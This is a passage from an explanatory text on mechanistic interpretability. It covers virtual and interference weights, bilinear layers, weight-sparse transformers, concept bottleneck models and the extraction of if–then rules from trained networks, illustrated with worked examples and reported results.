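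A virtual weight gives the earlier feature's effect on the later feature's total before the ReLU. If that total stays below zero, the later feature stays off, whatever the weight. The formula also covers only the direct path between the two features. Transformers also contain attention layers, which move information between words with strengths that depend on the text. Dunefsky and colleagues treat those strengths as given.

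They trained transcoders on language models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. One rater looked at 50 transcoder features and 50 sparse autoencoder features, without knowing which was which, to compare how easy they were to name. The rater found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. The transcoders also reproduced the models' predictions at least as well as the autoencoders did with the same number of active features, although the learning rate had been tuned for transcoders.

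A harder test was to work out what a hidden feature responds to without seeing any text that activates it. In GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's 120-million-parameter model, Dunefsky and colleagues picked a hidden feature at random and traced its inputs backwards. The strongest inputs came from earlier features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons inside citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and the texts that activate it confirmed this. The tracing used activity on particular prompts as well as virtual weights, so the weights alone did not identify the feature. They did nine such case studies, which is too few to show how often the method works. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) also separates the fixed connections between features from the activity that changes with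 each input, but in models of biological cells.

### Interference weights

Virtual weights can be large even when they serve no purpose in the network. Suppose two units carry two hidden features, whiskers with output direction (1, 0) and wheels with output direction (0.6, 0.8). In the next layer, a "cat" feature reads along (1, 0) and a "car" feature reads along (0.6, 0.8).

| Virtual weight | To "cat" | To "car" |
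|---|---|---|
| From whiskers | 1 | 0.6 |
| From wheels | 0.6 | 1 |

The table's weight of 0.6 from wheels to "cat" exists only because the two output directions overlap, although its size suggests that wheels are fairly strong evidence for a cat. If both later features have a bias of −0.6, an image with only wheels brings the "cat" total to 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so "cat" stays off, while whiskers alone bring it to 0.4. If whiskers and wheels never appear together in the data, the weight from wheels never changes the value of "cat".

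With just these two hidden features, the network could avoid the problem by having "cat" read along (1, −0.75). Its weight from whiskers would still be 1, and its weight from wheels would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The second unit would act as a suppressor variable, cancelling the wheels in the first. But if the same two units also carry leaves, no reading direction can avoid both wheels and leaves unless those two lie along the same line. A network that stores far more hidden features than it has units therefore has such *interference weights* almost everywhere.

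Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied interference weights in small networks whose ideal weights are known. One network had to pass 100 hidden features through 20 dimensions and reproduce each one. Ideally, each feature would have a positive weight to itself and zero weight to every other feature, but the trained network also had many non-zero weights between different features, which are the interference weights. When they trained a second network from a different random start, the weights from each feature to itself were positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

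In this example, one could ignore the small weights. Olah and colleagues then built a harder example, with 128 hidden features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated set of ideal connections. Its useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cut-off could separate them. The researchers describe their results as very preliminary and ask readers to give them low confidence. They also point out that interference weights are real parts of the network. These weights may help explain adversarial examples, which can activate combinations of features that never occur in ordinary data.

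Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues had met the problem in larger models in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), published on Anthropic's research site Transformer Circuits Thread. In an 18-layer language model, they took a hidden feature that makes the model name a game and listed its largest virtual weights. Many led to hidden features with no clear connection to games. Their correction multiplies each virtual weight $V_{ij}$ by a measure of how often the two hidden features are active together:

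$$V_{ij}\times\frac{\text{average of } a_i a_j}{\text{average of } a_j},$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activities of the earlier and later features. In the example of the cat, wheels and "cat" are never active together, so the corrected weight from wheels is 0. If whiskers always have an activity of 1 when present, the weight from whiskers stays at 1.

After the correction, many more of the game feature's connections made sense. But the ranking no longer reflects the weights alone. Some tiny virtual weights became large, which suggests that the ranking now depends heavily on the statistics of the data. Ameisen and colleagues add that it handles inhibition badly.

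They also restricted the subject matter by giving models 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and keeping only the hidden features active on at least ten of them. Most of the uncorrected virtual weights between these features were then interpretable. For instance, a feature for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" had direct positive weights to answers ending in 5. This analysis included Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, for which they trained a transcoder with 30 million hidden features. The transcoder's reconstructions still had a normalised error of about 22%, so the weights describe an imperfect copy of the model.

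*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies a model with one layer and 2.9 million parameters, small enough to measure what individual virtual weights do. The model processes the word ACETYLCHOLINE in fragments, and to complete it must finally predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" favours "utions", a fragment that never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight makes predictions worse whenever it affects them, but other paths in the model outweigh it.

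Turner and colleagues measured how much a virtual weight changes the model's predictions, and whether removing it makes them better or worse. A weight's size was a poor guide to either. For one hidden feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were useful and easy to understand. For another that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, the largest weights connected it to fragments in Arabic script. Weights along different paths can also cancel. The largest positive direct weights into one hidden feature, which responds to line breaks in computer code, come from positions in the text, but attention supplies almost exactly the opposite positional input, so the two add up to a nearly constant bias.

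Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on predictions raised the model's average error by only 0.01 nats, which means the probability it gave to the correct next fragment fell by about 1%. Removing 85% raised the error by 0.07 nats but still left about 50 million weights, because writing out every virtual weight had turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% improved the predictions on average, but Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the benefit. That would be 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the model. They conclude that a better way of removing interference is unlikely to make the model readable and that researchers need a better set of hidden features.

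### Bilinear layers

The other approach starts with the activation function, which is the reason a feature's local weight changes from input to input. A *bilinear layer* has none. Each of its hidden units computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them together:

$$h_j=\Big(\sum_i p_{ji}x_i\Big)\Big(\sum_k q_{jk}x_k\Big).$$

Without biases, every class score is then a sum over pairs of features:

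$$s_c=\sum_{i,k}Q_{ik}\,x_i x_k,\qquad Q_{ik}=\tfrac12\sum_j u_{cj}\,(p_{ji}q_{jk}+q_{ji}p_{jk}).$$

The table $Q$ comes from the weights alone and is the same for every input. Exclusive-or needs only one such unit, with $x_1-x_2$ for both of its sums. Its output is $(x_1-x_2)^2=x_1^2-2x_1x_2+x_2^2$, which gives this table:

| | First switch | Second switch |
|---|---|---|
| First switch | 1 | −1 |
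| Second switch | −1 | 1 |

Each switch adds 1 by itself, and the pair subtracts 2, so a fixed table of pairs captures the interaction that no single weight could.

The table also depends less on how the network computes its answers. Three ReLU networks for exclusive-or had connection weights of −1, 0 and +1 for the same switch. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, explain that two bilinear layers compute the same function for all inputs exactly when they have the same symmetric table. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, the table can vary a little, because $x^2=x$. A bilinear layer with biases could compute $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$ instead and give the same four answers. But those answers still require the interaction between the switches to be −2.

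A table of pairs is too long to read for images. With 784 pixels, it has 307,720 distinct entries for each digit. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, condense it with an eigendecomposition, a standard method of linear algebra that rewrites the score as a weighted sum of squares:

$$s_c=\sum_k \lambda_k\,(r_k\cdot x)^2 .$$

Each $r_k$ is a pattern the same size as the image, and $\lambda_k$ determines whether a match counts for or against the class and how much. Exclusive-or has a single pattern, proportional to (1, −1), with $\lambda=2$.

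On the MNIST digits, Pearce and colleagues found that dropping all but a handful of patterns per digit reduced accuracy by only about 0.01%. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive patterns respond to the top horizontal stroke in different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom part. The negative patterns were harder to describe. Across training runs, the strongest patterns had a similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical. The patterns were this clear only when the researchers added random noise to the training images. Without it, the patterns responded to stray pixels near the border, much as the weights of Tanay and Griffin's single-layer classifier did after standardising.

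Pearce and colleagues also tried a 2023 puzzle in which solvers must find the hidden rule a digit classifier has learned. The classifier answers "true" if an image resembles a particular picture of a 1 or that picture with black and white reversed. Earlier solvers had needed the data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the task, and the pattern with the largest $\lambda$ was the hidden picture. Squaring accounts for the reversed version, because a strong mismatch gives as high a square as a strong match. They could not apply the method to the original classifier, which had an ordinary activation function.

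In language models the inputs to a bilinear layer are themselves hidden values, so Pearce and colleagues first found hidden features with sparse autoencoders and then calculated the interactions between them. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, one hidden feature becomes active on negating words such as "not" and "never", and shifts the model's prediction from a negative next word towards a positive one, such as "good". Its table of interactions resembles a logical "and", because earlier hidden features for negating words have strong positive interactions with those that favour a negative next word, such as "bad", but neither kind interacts much with itself. The feature therefore needs both kinds to be active. Pearce and colleagues say they chose this example because it was clear. Two patterns predicted the feature's activity with a correlation of 0.66. Across many hidden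 features in models with 6, 12 and 16 layers, two patterns usually gave a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active.

Bilinear layers lose little in performance. In Pearce and colleagues' tests, they did as well as the usual layers for the same training time and slightly worse for the same amount of data. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports that they sometimes lag further behind, and proposes an activation function that closes the gap while keeping similar structure in the weights. The larger obstacle is that deployed language models still use layers with an activation function, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes, so anyone who wants bilinear layers has to train a model from scratch.

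Stacking bilinear layers brings back some of the difficulty, because a second layer multiplies products of feature pairs together, so the table needs an entry for every group of four features. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid writing out the table by working through the network one layer at a time. Their method compares two networks without any test data. They trained a classifier for photographs of house numbers to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. Comparing its weights with the original classifier's revealed the change and showed that it affected the digit 9, while comparing the two classifiers' answers on ordinary images did not reveal it. They have also applied the method to a two-layer language model. The method measures how much two networks differ, but finding out what the difference consists of still requires examining the weights.

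### Transformers with most weights set to zero

One can also keep the activation functions and reduce the number of connections. A hidden unit with only a few connections cannot easily take part in many unrelated calculations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

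They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or *circuit*, that could still do the task when every other unit was fixed at its average value. The circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error.

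The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention layer uses the first to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text. These components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues think someone might have found the circuit without knowing the task. The circuit for closing nested lists would be much harder to find that way, because its six main channels have 283 connections and other parts add 1,217.

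Understanding the list circuit let Gao and colleagues predict where the model would fail. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so they reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The complete model did make mistakes on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to use. At a fixed total size, a sparser model is less capable, but increasing the total size while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both the model's ability and the readability of its circuits. Gao and colleagues had not managed to exceed tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they do not expect to train the most capable models this way.

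A small circuit may also misrepresent the model it came from. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with simple English stories and again found smaller circuits in sparse models, clearly on two tasks and less clearly on a third. Drori then tested a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had never learned such a rule. The circuit for the corresponding sensible task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

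In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender, whereas the full model gave the correct word an average probability of 81%. The search had found a shortcut that the model did not rely on. Drori attributes the failure to the search method, which can select any set of units that gives the right answers, and draws no conclusion about sparse training.

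In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) do not choose a task in advance. They set one weight to zero, find the places in a large text where the model's predictions change most, and have another language model write a short rule describing those places. Then they test the rule on new text. A weight passes if keeping it only where the rule applies preserves at least 75% of its benefit and keeping it only elsewhere preserves at most 25%. The rule must also apply to no more than half of the text.

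| Model | Non-zero weights that reliably pass |
|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on code by Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but at least 85% of the non-zero weights still fail. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, such as after an opening quotation mark, and not what it contributes there.

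In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) make connections in existing models sparse by approximating a weight matrix as the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros. This creates new intermediate units, each connected to a few inputs and a few outputs. Fitting the matrices took less than 1% of the data needed to train a transcoder of equal accuracy, and the circuits had fewer connections. They replaced all 48 attention and hidden-layer matrices in GPT-2 Small, after some further training of the non-zero values. In Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model they tried, they replaced a single matrix.

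Yan and colleagues rank units by their estimated effect on a task instead of searching for the set that gives the lowest error, which makes the shortcuts that Drori found less likely. But a unit with few connections may still have no meaning. Goodfire's *interpreting lm parameters* describes a related approach, parameter decomposition, which splits the weights into components and can treat attention layers the same way as hidden layers.

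### Naming the hidden units in advance

With a *concept bottleneck model*, researchers don't have to discover what the last hidden units mean. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed the design in 2020 and tried it on bird photographs and knee X-rays, using standard image classifiers with roughly 10 to 25 million weights. People first label the training images with concepts, such as whether a bird has a yellow beak. The network learns to predict these concepts, and a final layer predicts the class from the concepts alone. That layer is a single-layer network with named features, so researchers can read its weights directly. Pearce and colleagues note that someone has to label the concepts and that the model is usually less accurate than one that can learn its own concepts.

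A unit can also transmit information that its name doesn't describe, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose a network classifies photographs of gulls and blackbirds, all with yellow beaks, and one of its concepts is "yellow beak". If the network learns concepts and classes together, it may output 0.99 for this concept when the background is water and 0.90 when the background is trees. Both values round to "yes", so the concept looks correctly predicted. But with a weight of 100 and a bias of −95, the score for "gull" is 4 over water and −5 among trees. Someone reading the weight would conclude that a yellow beak is strong evidence for a gull, when the classifier is using the background to tell the birds apart.

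An analyst can detect extra information in a concept's value by correcting the value by hand. Both birds have yellow beaks, so the correct value is 1, which gives every bird a score of 5 and makes the classifier label all the blackbirds as gulls. Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 before the final layer would stop information from passing this way. The classifier would then need another concept, such as body colour, to tell the birds apart, and leaving out a concept that matters makes it less accurate. Training the concept units on their labels alone removes the training pressure to pass on extra information, but some may still get through. For example, if beaks are harder to see against trees, the network's confidence will be lower there.

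Even without leakage, the layers below the concepts are an ordinary network. A unit trained to predict "yellow beak" may be relying on something other than the beak that yellow-beaked birds have in common.

### Boolean formulas in the signs of weights

Some ordinary networks with a hidden layer can be interpreted from their weights without extra training, even though their units are polysemantic. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) study networks that learn Boolean formulas, which combine yes-or-no features with "and", "or" and "not". They look mainly at whether each weight is positive, negative or zero, and propose that a network represents each part of a formula with a particular set of hidden units, called its *code*.

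For example, a small network that computes "($x_1$ and $x_2$) or ($x_3$ and $x_4$) or ($x_5$ and $x_6$)" has three hidden units, each with a bias of −1 and incoming weights that are all 0 or 1.

| Hidden unit | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | $x_5$ | $x_6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | 0 | 0 | + | + |
| 2 | + | + | + | + | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | + | + | + | + |

Each unit responds to two different pairs, so no unit has a single meaning. If every unit has an outgoing weight of 1, all six features get a connection weight of 2, so the connection weights don't distinguish the pairs either. But the two features in each pair, such as $x_1$ and $x_2$, have identical columns that differ from all the others, so the columns show which features belong together.

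The codes also show how the network distinguishes a real pair from an accidental one. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are on, units 1 and 2 both output 1, so the total is 2. When $x_1$ and $x_3$ are on, only unit 2 outputs 1, so the total is 1. A threshold of 1.5 separates the two cases. If $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_5$ are all on, however, each unit outputs 1 and the network wrongly outputs "yes", because overlapping codes interfere in the same way as overlapping directions.

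Adler and colleagues found such codes in networks trained by ordinary gradient descent, far more often than expected by chance. They recovered the complete calculation from the weights for formulas without "not" and for a simple one-dimensional version of an image task. They also found that as a formula gets longer, the network runs out of room for codes that overlap only slightly, and its accuracy breaks down. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, they propose undoing the codes one layer at a time, but so far they have tried this only on networks with one hidden layer plus an initial layer that mixes the inputs, and on some with several outputs.

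## Extracting if–then rules from trained networks

Adler and colleagues recovered an exact formula from the weights of a small network, and such a formula is easy to restate as rules. *Rule extraction* aims to turn trained networks in general into if–then rules that reproduce or approximate their behaviour, such as "if the applicant has a job and no recent default, approve". A rule can combine several features, so it can express an interaction that a single weight per feature cannot.

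*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) classified the methods by how much they use the network's internal structure, and most later surveys have done the same. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) summarises the three types. Decompositional, or *unit-by-unit*, methods write rules for each hidden and output unit and then combine them. Pedagogical, or *query-based*, methods ignore the weights, run the network on many inputs and look for rules that fit its outputs. Eclectic methods mix the two.

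### One unit as a set of rules

Suppose a unit has four yes/no inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, with weights 4, 3, 3 and −2. It outputs 1, or "fires", when its weighted sum is above 5, and 0 otherwise.

| Which of $a$, $b$, $c$ hold | Sum if $d$ is absent | Sum if $d$ is present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −2 |
| $a$ only | 4 | 2 |
| $b$ only, or $c$ only | 3 | 1 |
| $b$ and $c$ | 6 | 4 |
| $a$ and one of the others | 7 | 5 |
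| All three | 10 | 8 |

The unit fires if $a$, $b$ and $c$ all hold, or if $d$ is absent and at least two of them hold. (A sum of exactly 5 is not enough.)

With four inputs we can check all 16 cases. For units with more inputs, the standard unit-by-unit method is a *subset search*, which tests sets of conditions instead of complete inputs. A set of conditions is a valid rule if the unit fires even when every other input takes its least favourable value. The signs of the weights show that only the presence of $a$, $b$ or $c$, or the absence of $d$, can help the unit fire.

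If we assume nothing, the lowest possible sum is −2. The presence of $a$ raises this minimum by 4, $b$ and $c$ raise it by 3 each, and the absence of $d$ raises it by 2. A rule needs conditions that raise it by more than 7 in total. The strongest single condition raises it by only 4, so no single condition is enough. The strongest pair, $a$ and $b$, raises it by exactly 7, so no pair is enough either. All four sets of three conditions succeed, with totals of 10, 9, 9 and 8:

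- if $a$ and $b$ and $c$, fire
- if $a$ and $b$ and not $d$, fire
- if $a$ and $c$ and not $d$, fire
- if $b$ and $c$ and not $d$, fire

Larger sets only add unnecessary conditions to these rules, so the search can stop.

Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, explains how much the signs of the weights reduce the number of possible rules. Without the signs, each input could appear in a rule as present, appear as absent, or be left out, which gives $3^n$ possible rules for $n$ inputs. With them, each input either appears in its helpful form or is left out, which gives $2^n$. For 20 inputs, the number falls from about 3.5 billion to about a million. Trying the strongest conditions first shortens the search further, but the worst case still grows exponentially. Some early methods therefore limited the length of a rule. A limit of three conditions leaves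 only 1,351 candidates for 20 inputs, but the search misses every longer rule.

The number of valid rules can also become very large. Barceló and colleagues showed that finding one smallest sufficient reason is easy for a single unit, but a complete description needs all the rules. Suppose a unit has 20 equal weights and fires when at least ten of its inputs hold. Each set of ten inputs is a separate rule, so the unit has 184,756 rules.

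### "M of N" rules

A person would describe that unit in one line, as "at least 10 of these 20". This is an *M-of-N rule*, which requires at least M of N listed conditions to hold. The four rules for the example unit also reduce to one such rule, "at least 3 of ($a$, $b$, $c$, not $d$)".

Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik used rules of this form to shorten both the search and the resulting rules. According to Craven, their method groups similar weights and treats the inputs in each group as interchangeable. In the example, we could replace the weights 4, 3 and 3 with their average, 3.33. The result then depends only on how many of the three inputs hold and whether $d$ holds, which leaves 8 cases instead of 16. Two of the three inputs give 6.67 without $d$ and 4.67 with it, and all three give 10 without $d$ and 8 with it, so the unit fires in the same cases as before.

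The averaging can also introduce errors. If the threshold were 3.5, the original unit would fire for $a$ alone, because 4 is above 3.5, but the averaged unit would not. The shortcut is therefore safest when the weights in each group are nearly equal. Towell and Shavlik developed it for networks that start from hand-written rules. The weights in these networks begin in tight groups and mostly stay there during training. For ordinary networks, Craven and Shavlik later added a term to the training objective that pulls the weights into groups.

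### Rules that mention hidden units

If a network has a hidden layer, the unit-by-unit approach gives one set of rules for each hidden unit and another for each class. The class rules have hidden units as their conditions. *Translation of a neural network into a rule-based expert system* (Fu, 1995), a patent filed in 1991, calls these conditions "undefined hidden concepts". In Fu's example of a network that identifies poisonous mushrooms, a hidden unit might stand for a known family of mushrooms, and an expert would accept a rule that mentions it. Another unit might respond to a tapering stalk, a conical cap, purple spores and a smell of almonds, a combination that mushroom experts have no name for.

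Fu removes the unnamed conditions by substitution. Exclusive-or shows how this works. One hidden unit is on when at least one switch is on, and the other when both are, so the rule for "yes" is "the first unit is on and the second is off". The first unit is on if $x_1$ is on, or if $x_2$ is on. The second is off if $x_1$ is off, or if $x_2$ is off. Combining these gives four candidates:

| | Second unit off because $x_1$ is off | Second unit off because $x_2$ is off |
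|---|---|---|
| **First unit on because $x_1$ is on** | Contradiction | $x_1$ on and $x_2$ off |
| **First unit on because $x_2$ is on** | $x_2$ on and $x_1$ off | Contradiction |

After Fu's method deletes the contradictions, the two remaining rules describe exactly when the answer is "yes", and neither contains a hidden unit.

In larger networks, substitution can multiply the rules faster than deletion removes them. If a rule for a class requires three hidden units to be on, and each has four rules like the unit with inputs $a$ to $d$, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. With five such units, there are 1,024. The rules also get longer. Fu allows up to five conditions per rule in each layer, so after three layers a rule can have 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 conditions.

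The method also has to treat every hidden unit as either on or off. Fu suggests, for example, counting a hidden unit as off when its activation is below 0.4 and on when it is above 0.6. Craven objects that hidden units in trained networks often use the values in between, so rounding them may change what the network computes.

Fu tested the method on a public collection of 8,124 mushrooms. The network had 127 inputs, 63 hidden units and 8,127 connections, and the method extracted 233 rules from it. These rules classified 99.6% of 1,000 test mushrooms correctly, more than the network itself. Only 67 of the rules matched any of the 1,000 training examples. The other 166 describe how the network would classify combinations of features that did not appear in those examples.

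### Trepan

Craven proposed a query-based method called Trepan that does not examine hidden units. It produces a *decision tree*, a sequence of tests in which each result leads either to another test or to a class. Every path from the first test to a class is an if–then rule.

Ordinary tree-learning programs start with labelled examples, choose the test that best separates the classes, split the examples by the result, and repeat this on each part. Trepan follows the same steps with three changes. First, the labels come from the network, so the tree learns the network's answers, including its mistakes. Second, Trepan can generate more examples when repeated splitting leaves too few to choose the next test reliably. It creates inputs that satisfy all the tests so far and runs the network on them until it has enough examples, which was 10,000 in Craven's main experiments. Third, the tests can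 be M-of-N conditions.

The invented examples need to be realistic because a small tree cannot match the network everywhere and should match it best on inputs that occur in practice. Trepan draws each feature's value from that feature's values in the training data. This ignores correlations between features, but Trepan partly compensates by re-estimating each feature's distribution from the training examples that reach each part of the tree.

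Craven tested Trepan on six classification tasks: finding protein-coding regions in bacterial DNA, diagnosing heart disease, predicting the stress of English syllables, finding DNA sequences called promoters, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, and predicting US Congress members' parties from their votes. *Fidelity* is the percentage of test examples for which the tree and the network give the same answer. C4.5 is a standard program that learns trees directly from the data.

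| Task | Network accuracy | Trepan accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan fidelity | Tests in Trepan's tree | Tests in C4.5's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 93.1% | 90.4% | 94.1% | 9.0 | 153.3 |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 83.2% | 74.6% | 96.0% | 10.7 | 15.5 |
| Syllable stress | 87.2% | 83.9% | 80.9% | 91.0% | 26.2 | 87.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.4% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 11.7 | 7.0 |
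| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 63.3% | 60.7% | 89.3% | 9.5 | 35.0 |
| Party | 92.2% | 91.3% | 89.7% | 96.8% | 11.5 | 11.2 |

(The figures are averages over several divisions of the data into training and test sets.)

Trepan's trees were less accurate than the networks on every task, but more accurate than C4.5's trees. Craven chose tasks on which networks beat ordinary trees, because otherwise there would be little reason to extract rules from a network. A second tree-learning program that also used M-of-N tests was more accurate than Trepan on syllable stress, at 85.3%, but less accurate on the other five tasks.

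The number of tests makes some trees look simpler than they are. The promoter trees had about 12 tests each, but the tests in each tree referred to features 105.5 times in total, or about nine times per test. C4.5's trees for the same task contained seven feature references. Still, the M-of-N tests were useful for this task, because a tree with just one of them matched the network better than much larger trees whose tests each used a single feature.

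The networks had one hidden layer or none, except for the telephone task, where Trepan extracted one tree from 20 networks whose predictions were combined. Trepan could do this because a query-based method uses only a model's outputs. Such a method also works on models that aren't neural networks. *ReasonX* (2026) fits a tree to XGBoost, the combination of many decision trees that appeared in Ledent and Liu's comparison. A tree at most three tests deep matched XGBoost's predictions in 92.1% of cases. Deeper trees can match them more often, but their rules are more complex.

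Craven also applied Trepan to a network that controlled lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. The network had learned to estimate the value of stopping at the next floor and the value of continuing. A tree with only four tests chose the same action as the network in about 90% of situations. Most disagreements occurred where the network's estimates for the two actions were close. Fidelity gives every disagreement the same weight, so it can make a tree look worse than it is.

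Correlation between features can also give a tree a high fidelity score when it tests the wrong feature. Suppose nearly all of a lender's high earners own their homes, and the network uses only income. A tree that tests only home ownership would then agree with the network on almost every recorded applicant, but the two would differ on a high earner who rents. Trepan helps expose this difference because it draws each feature separately, so its invented applicants would include many high earners who rent. But Craven measured fidelity on real test examples, so the score alone cannot show that a tree uses the same features as the network.

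### Faithful rules and accurate rules

Researchers have usually wanted extracted rules to have both high fidelity and high accuracy. Zhou points out that the two aims conflict whenever the network is wrong. If $f_R(x)$ is the rules' answer for input $x$, $f_N(x)$ the network's answer and $h(x)$ the correct one, then

$$\text{fidelity} = P\big(f_R(x) = f_N(x)\big), \qquad \text{accuracy} = P\big(f_R(x) = h(x)\big).$$

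For an input where $f_N(x)$ differs from $h(x)$, the rules can match one or the other, but not both.

Suppose a two-class network is right on 90 of 100 test cases, and the rules extracted from it agree with it on 95, which is 95% fidelity. The rules are right on 95 cases if the network was wrong on all five where they disagree, but on only 85 if it was right on all five. Rules with 100% fidelity would be right on exactly 90, so raising the fidelity of the 95%-accurate rules to 100% would lower their accuracy to 90%.

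Craven's results for heart disease include both kinds of disagreement. The trees disagreed with the networks on 4.0% of patients and were 1.3 percentage points less accurate. Since there are only two classes, the trees must have corrected the networks on about 1.35% of patients and introduced new errors on about 2.65%.

Zhou concludes that researchers have confused two goals. One is to obtain a classifier that is accurate and easy to read, using the network only as a tool to produce it. Zhou calls this rule extraction *using* neural networks and argues that it should not be judged by fidelity. The other is to understand a particular network, which Zhou calls rule extraction *for* neural networks. For this goal, accuracy is irrelevant, and rules more accurate than the network are a bad sign.

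Fu's mushroom rules were more accurate than the network, which is a strength by the first standard but a defect by the second, because they correctly classified some mushrooms that the network got wrong. Someone who read the rules to find out which poisonous mushrooms the network would call edible could miss those cases.

### Deep networks

*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers that describe 81 methods. Most methods were designed for networks with at most three hidden layers. Unit-by-unit methods need a lot of computation even for these networks, and they assume that each hidden unit is roughly on or off and stands for something meaningful. The evidence on polysemantic units suggests that the second assumption is often false. El Mekkaoui and colleagues therefore consider query-based methods the most suitable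 for deep networks, but warn that these methods only approximate the network.

However, query-based methods can fail badly even on small networks. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods on several tasks. In one, a version of exclusive-or, each input was ten random numbers between 0 and 1, and the class depended on whether exactly one of the first two was above 0.5. Another task, MAGIC, was to distinguish gamma rays from other particles in telescope data.

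| Method | Exclusive-or: fidelity | Exclusive-or: rules | MAGIC: fidelity | MAGIC: rules | MAGIC: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5.0 (query-based) | 53.0% | 1 | 85.4% | 57.8 | 1.9 s |
| ECLAIRE | 91.4% | 87.0 | 87.4% | 392.2 | 240 s |
| CGXPLAIN | 92.4% | 3.6 | 91.5% | 7.4 | 44.6 s |
| NEUROLOGIC | 90.3% | 10.8 | 90.8% | 6.0 | 17.0 s |

C5.0, the successor to C4.5, did little better than guessing on exclusive-or, probably because it chooses one feature at a time and neither of the two relevant numbers predicts the class by itself. A single-layer network gives both switches a weight of zero for the same reason. The other three methods use the hidden units, where the network has already combined the two numbers.

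Geng and colleagues also applied NEUROLOGIC to a much larger network, a six-layer transformer with 66 million parameters that classifies tweets as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad. For each emotion, the method picks the hidden units in one layer that best separate tweets with that emotion from the rest and gives each unit a threshold above which it counts as on. It then builds rules from the combinations of units that are on and off and simplifies them with a decision tree.

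For the last layer, this produced 114 rules with about five conditions each. They classified 80.58% of the test tweets correctly, compared with 80.59% for the network. The rules and the network could still agree on as few as 61% of the tweets if they were wrong about different ones. The rules' conditions are also hidden units, which are undefined concepts like Fu's. Because the rules start from the last layer, they leave out nearly all of the network's computation. Rules from the first layer classified only 38.92% of the tweets correctly.

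Geng and colleagues then tried to express the rules in terms of words. They hid one word at a time and noted which omissions switched a rule off. The most important rule for sadness depended on words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression". A detector of sad tweets that used the words found this way had an F1 score of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for a standard dictionary of emotional words. The F1 score combines the share of flagged tweets that are sad with the share of sad tweets that are flagged, and a perfect detector scores 1. The word list is a poor substitute for the original rules, which are about hidden units and nearly match the network's accuracy.

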